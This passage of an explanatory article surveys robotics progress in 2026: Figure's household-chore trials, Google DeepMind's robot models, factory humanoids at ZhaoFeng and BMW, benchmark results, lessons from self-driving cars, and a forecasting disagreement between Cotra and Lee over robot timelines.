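| Trial at a laundry | Physical Intelligence's π0.6 | handling laundry | no human help 92% of the time |
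| Routine factory work | Leju's Kuavo | loading and unloading parts | above 98% success, at less than half a worker's speed |

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the strict rules of Figure's trial in September. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, with the corners within an inch of one another. It also had to make a bed. An attempt failed if the robot only partly finished the job or if a person stepped in for safety.

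The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version of the model that had not learned from Figure's video of people succeeded only 9% of the time. Helix 2.5 had half as much data about the chores as the previous model, but did as well in unfamiliar homes as that model had done at a single site where it had trained. These are large gains in generalising to new rooms and objects, though the robots had already practised all three chores elsewhere.

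Robots score lower when they are judged on whole chores, because small errors accumulate. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would clear the room in only about 56% of attempts. Whole-chore scores are still relevant to usefulness, because the owner would have to look for any toy the robot missed. Speed is another weakness. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the robot in one of Figure's videos took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

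Google DeepMind has improved its robot models quickly. In July it released Gemini Robotics 2, a single model that can control a humanoid's whole body and lets robots work as a team, although its dexterity still lagged (Constantin, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, 2026). Version 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate are relative, so if the old model succeeded at a task 40% of the time, the new one would succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

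Robot models have done worse in tests by other researchers. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot models on tasks that need common sense, such as picking up a partly hidden object, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Models with different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so a better design alone may not solve the problem. The five did not include π0.7, Helix 2.5 or Gemini Robotics 2.5, which might have done better.

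Results also depend heavily on the task. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), every model could move a pen at least 70% of the time, but none could sort objects by colour more than 10% of the time. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven tasks and four types of robot, giving each model the same task-specific training. The average success rates were 36% for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, 51% for GR00T N1.7 and 74% for LM-X. The researchers built LM-X, so they had an interest in the outcome, but even their model failed about a quarter of the time after this training.

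Robotics has few neutral comparisons of models. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare pairs of models on real robots, and each evaluator could choose the tasks and surroundings. The resulting rankings were more accurate than those from conventional central tests. A similar comparison of the newest commercial models would show how much of their lead comes from companies testing their own robots on chores they chose themselves.

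### Robots at work

Robots do best where the surroundings hardly change. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. At a 96% success rate, a person would have to correct 40 trays in every 1,000, if each tray counts as one attempt. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, says developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

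A Chinese maker of wheel bearings, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, has gone further and put humanoids to work in routine production. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that its robots handled more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. They first needed about 15,000 practice grasps, partly because oil stains, changing light and passing workers made the factory harder to work in than a laboratory. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. At 15 seconds a part, one worker could do the year's work of about a dozen robots in roughly 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

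BMW's pilot in South Carolina was on a similar scale. Salvador reports that Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and that BMW added safety barriers around it. The laundry trial measured how often a robot needed help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) also describes a warehouse where the same model packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds.

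Household robots are on sale, but they still depend on people. 1X is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO comes with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores, which may let a stranger see inside the house. A chore that NEO finishes with the expert's help is useful to the owner but is weak evidence of what the AI can do.

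Some companies plan to use many more humanoids. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year warehouse plan that depends on successful trials. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in factories owned by Schaeffler, a German supplier, by 2032. The first are due to start moving boxes this month. Companies install far more ordinary industrial robots every year than either plan includes.

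### What happened with self-driving cars

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it sold rides in parts of five American metropolitan areas. Waymo's own researchers examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on similar roads.

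Lee recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. That proved very hard to predict, because rare situations differ from one another and each may need its own solution. Once the cars worked, Waymo was delayed further because it had to build more of them and get permission to run them. Lee expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless. He has a good record on this subject, having won a bet in March 2026 that he made in 2010 about autonomous vehicles.

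Sidewalk delivery robots already worked six years ago, when Lee visited the company Starship. Lee wrote that its robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back.

Rare situations should be more of a problem for household robots than for factory robots. Every home has its own furniture, pets and clutter, whereas a factory can fix the position of the bins and put up a barrier. Factories are more likely to run into Starship's problem. A robot that loads parts correctly but takes twice as long as a worker has to be cheap and durable to be worth buying. It also competes with fixed robotic arms, some of which finish the same job in 10 seconds.

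Household robots have an easier task than self-driving cars in one respect. A badly folded towel does no harm, so a company can sell a robot that often fails at folding, while a car that often failed would kill people. Robots could therefore enter homes earlier and collect data as they worked. But carmakers already knew how to build a reliable car when Google started working on self-driving, and a car mainly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on, using hands that are still under development.

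### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could sustain itself if every human died, a much later milestone than useful robots. Machines would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, repair one another and build more AI. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

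Lee doesn't think today's humanoid robots come close to the human body's combination of dexterity, low cost and durability. A hand has a great many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when cut, and a person can work for decades. Even after a prototype matches this combination, he estimates that it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more affordable robots. Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the textbooks and machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on experience with particular machines.

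Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. She expects companies to train AI on the specialised knowledge of chip workers, because automating that work would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. A superintelligent AI, she points out, might find a different route, such as tiny machines based on biology.

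The projected number of robots is consistent with either forecast. City News Service expects Chinese companies to ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. If shipments then doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass one million in 2030 and 100 million in 2036. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so production could keep pace with her forecast. Lee accepts that manufacturing trends are fairly predictable once they begin, but he objects that a million robots can't replace a million people if the robots break down every week.

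This year's results support Cotra on the AI that controls robots. Figure kept the robot the same and changed only what the model had learned, and the success rate rose from 9% to 56%. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth, so a wider range of recordings should keep helping. General AI models are also speeding up robot development. DeepMind uses Gemini 4 Argon to turn camera footage into thousands of simulated trials and to help find out why a robot failed. It is much less clear that robots are becoming cheap and easy to repair, which is what Lee says would change his mind.

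Lee expects robots to become useful well before his 50 years are up, with machines taking over 95% to 99% of many physical jobs and people doing the rest. Often the machine won't be a humanoid, because it is cheaper to bolt an arm to the floor and have a person bring it the parts. Lee also thinks that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Lunt's prediction that there will be no useful humanoids by the end of 2027 is therefore much more likely to be proved wrong than Lee's. The bearing factory is already close to a counterexample, depending on how slow a robot can be and still count as useful.

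### New functions or better quality

Robots are gaining new functions, mostly in factories, and getting better at the ones they have. Sorting mixed parts into trays without a program for each movement is a new function for a humanoid if a person is there to handle the few failures. ZhaoFeng's robots are also now accurate enough to use, but they need to be faster, which would improve a function they already have.

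In homes, most of the change so far has been in how well robots do chores, not in what people can use them for. A robot that finishes 56% of chores in unfamiliar rooms is far better than one that finishes 9%, but few people would leave either alone in the house. The improvement could still give robots a new function fairly soon for owners who don't mind a slow robot and are willing to finish what it leaves undone. Someone who can't do that, such as a frail person living alone, would need a robot that almost never fails. The experience with self-driving cars suggests that reaching that level of reliability could take longer than all the progress so far.
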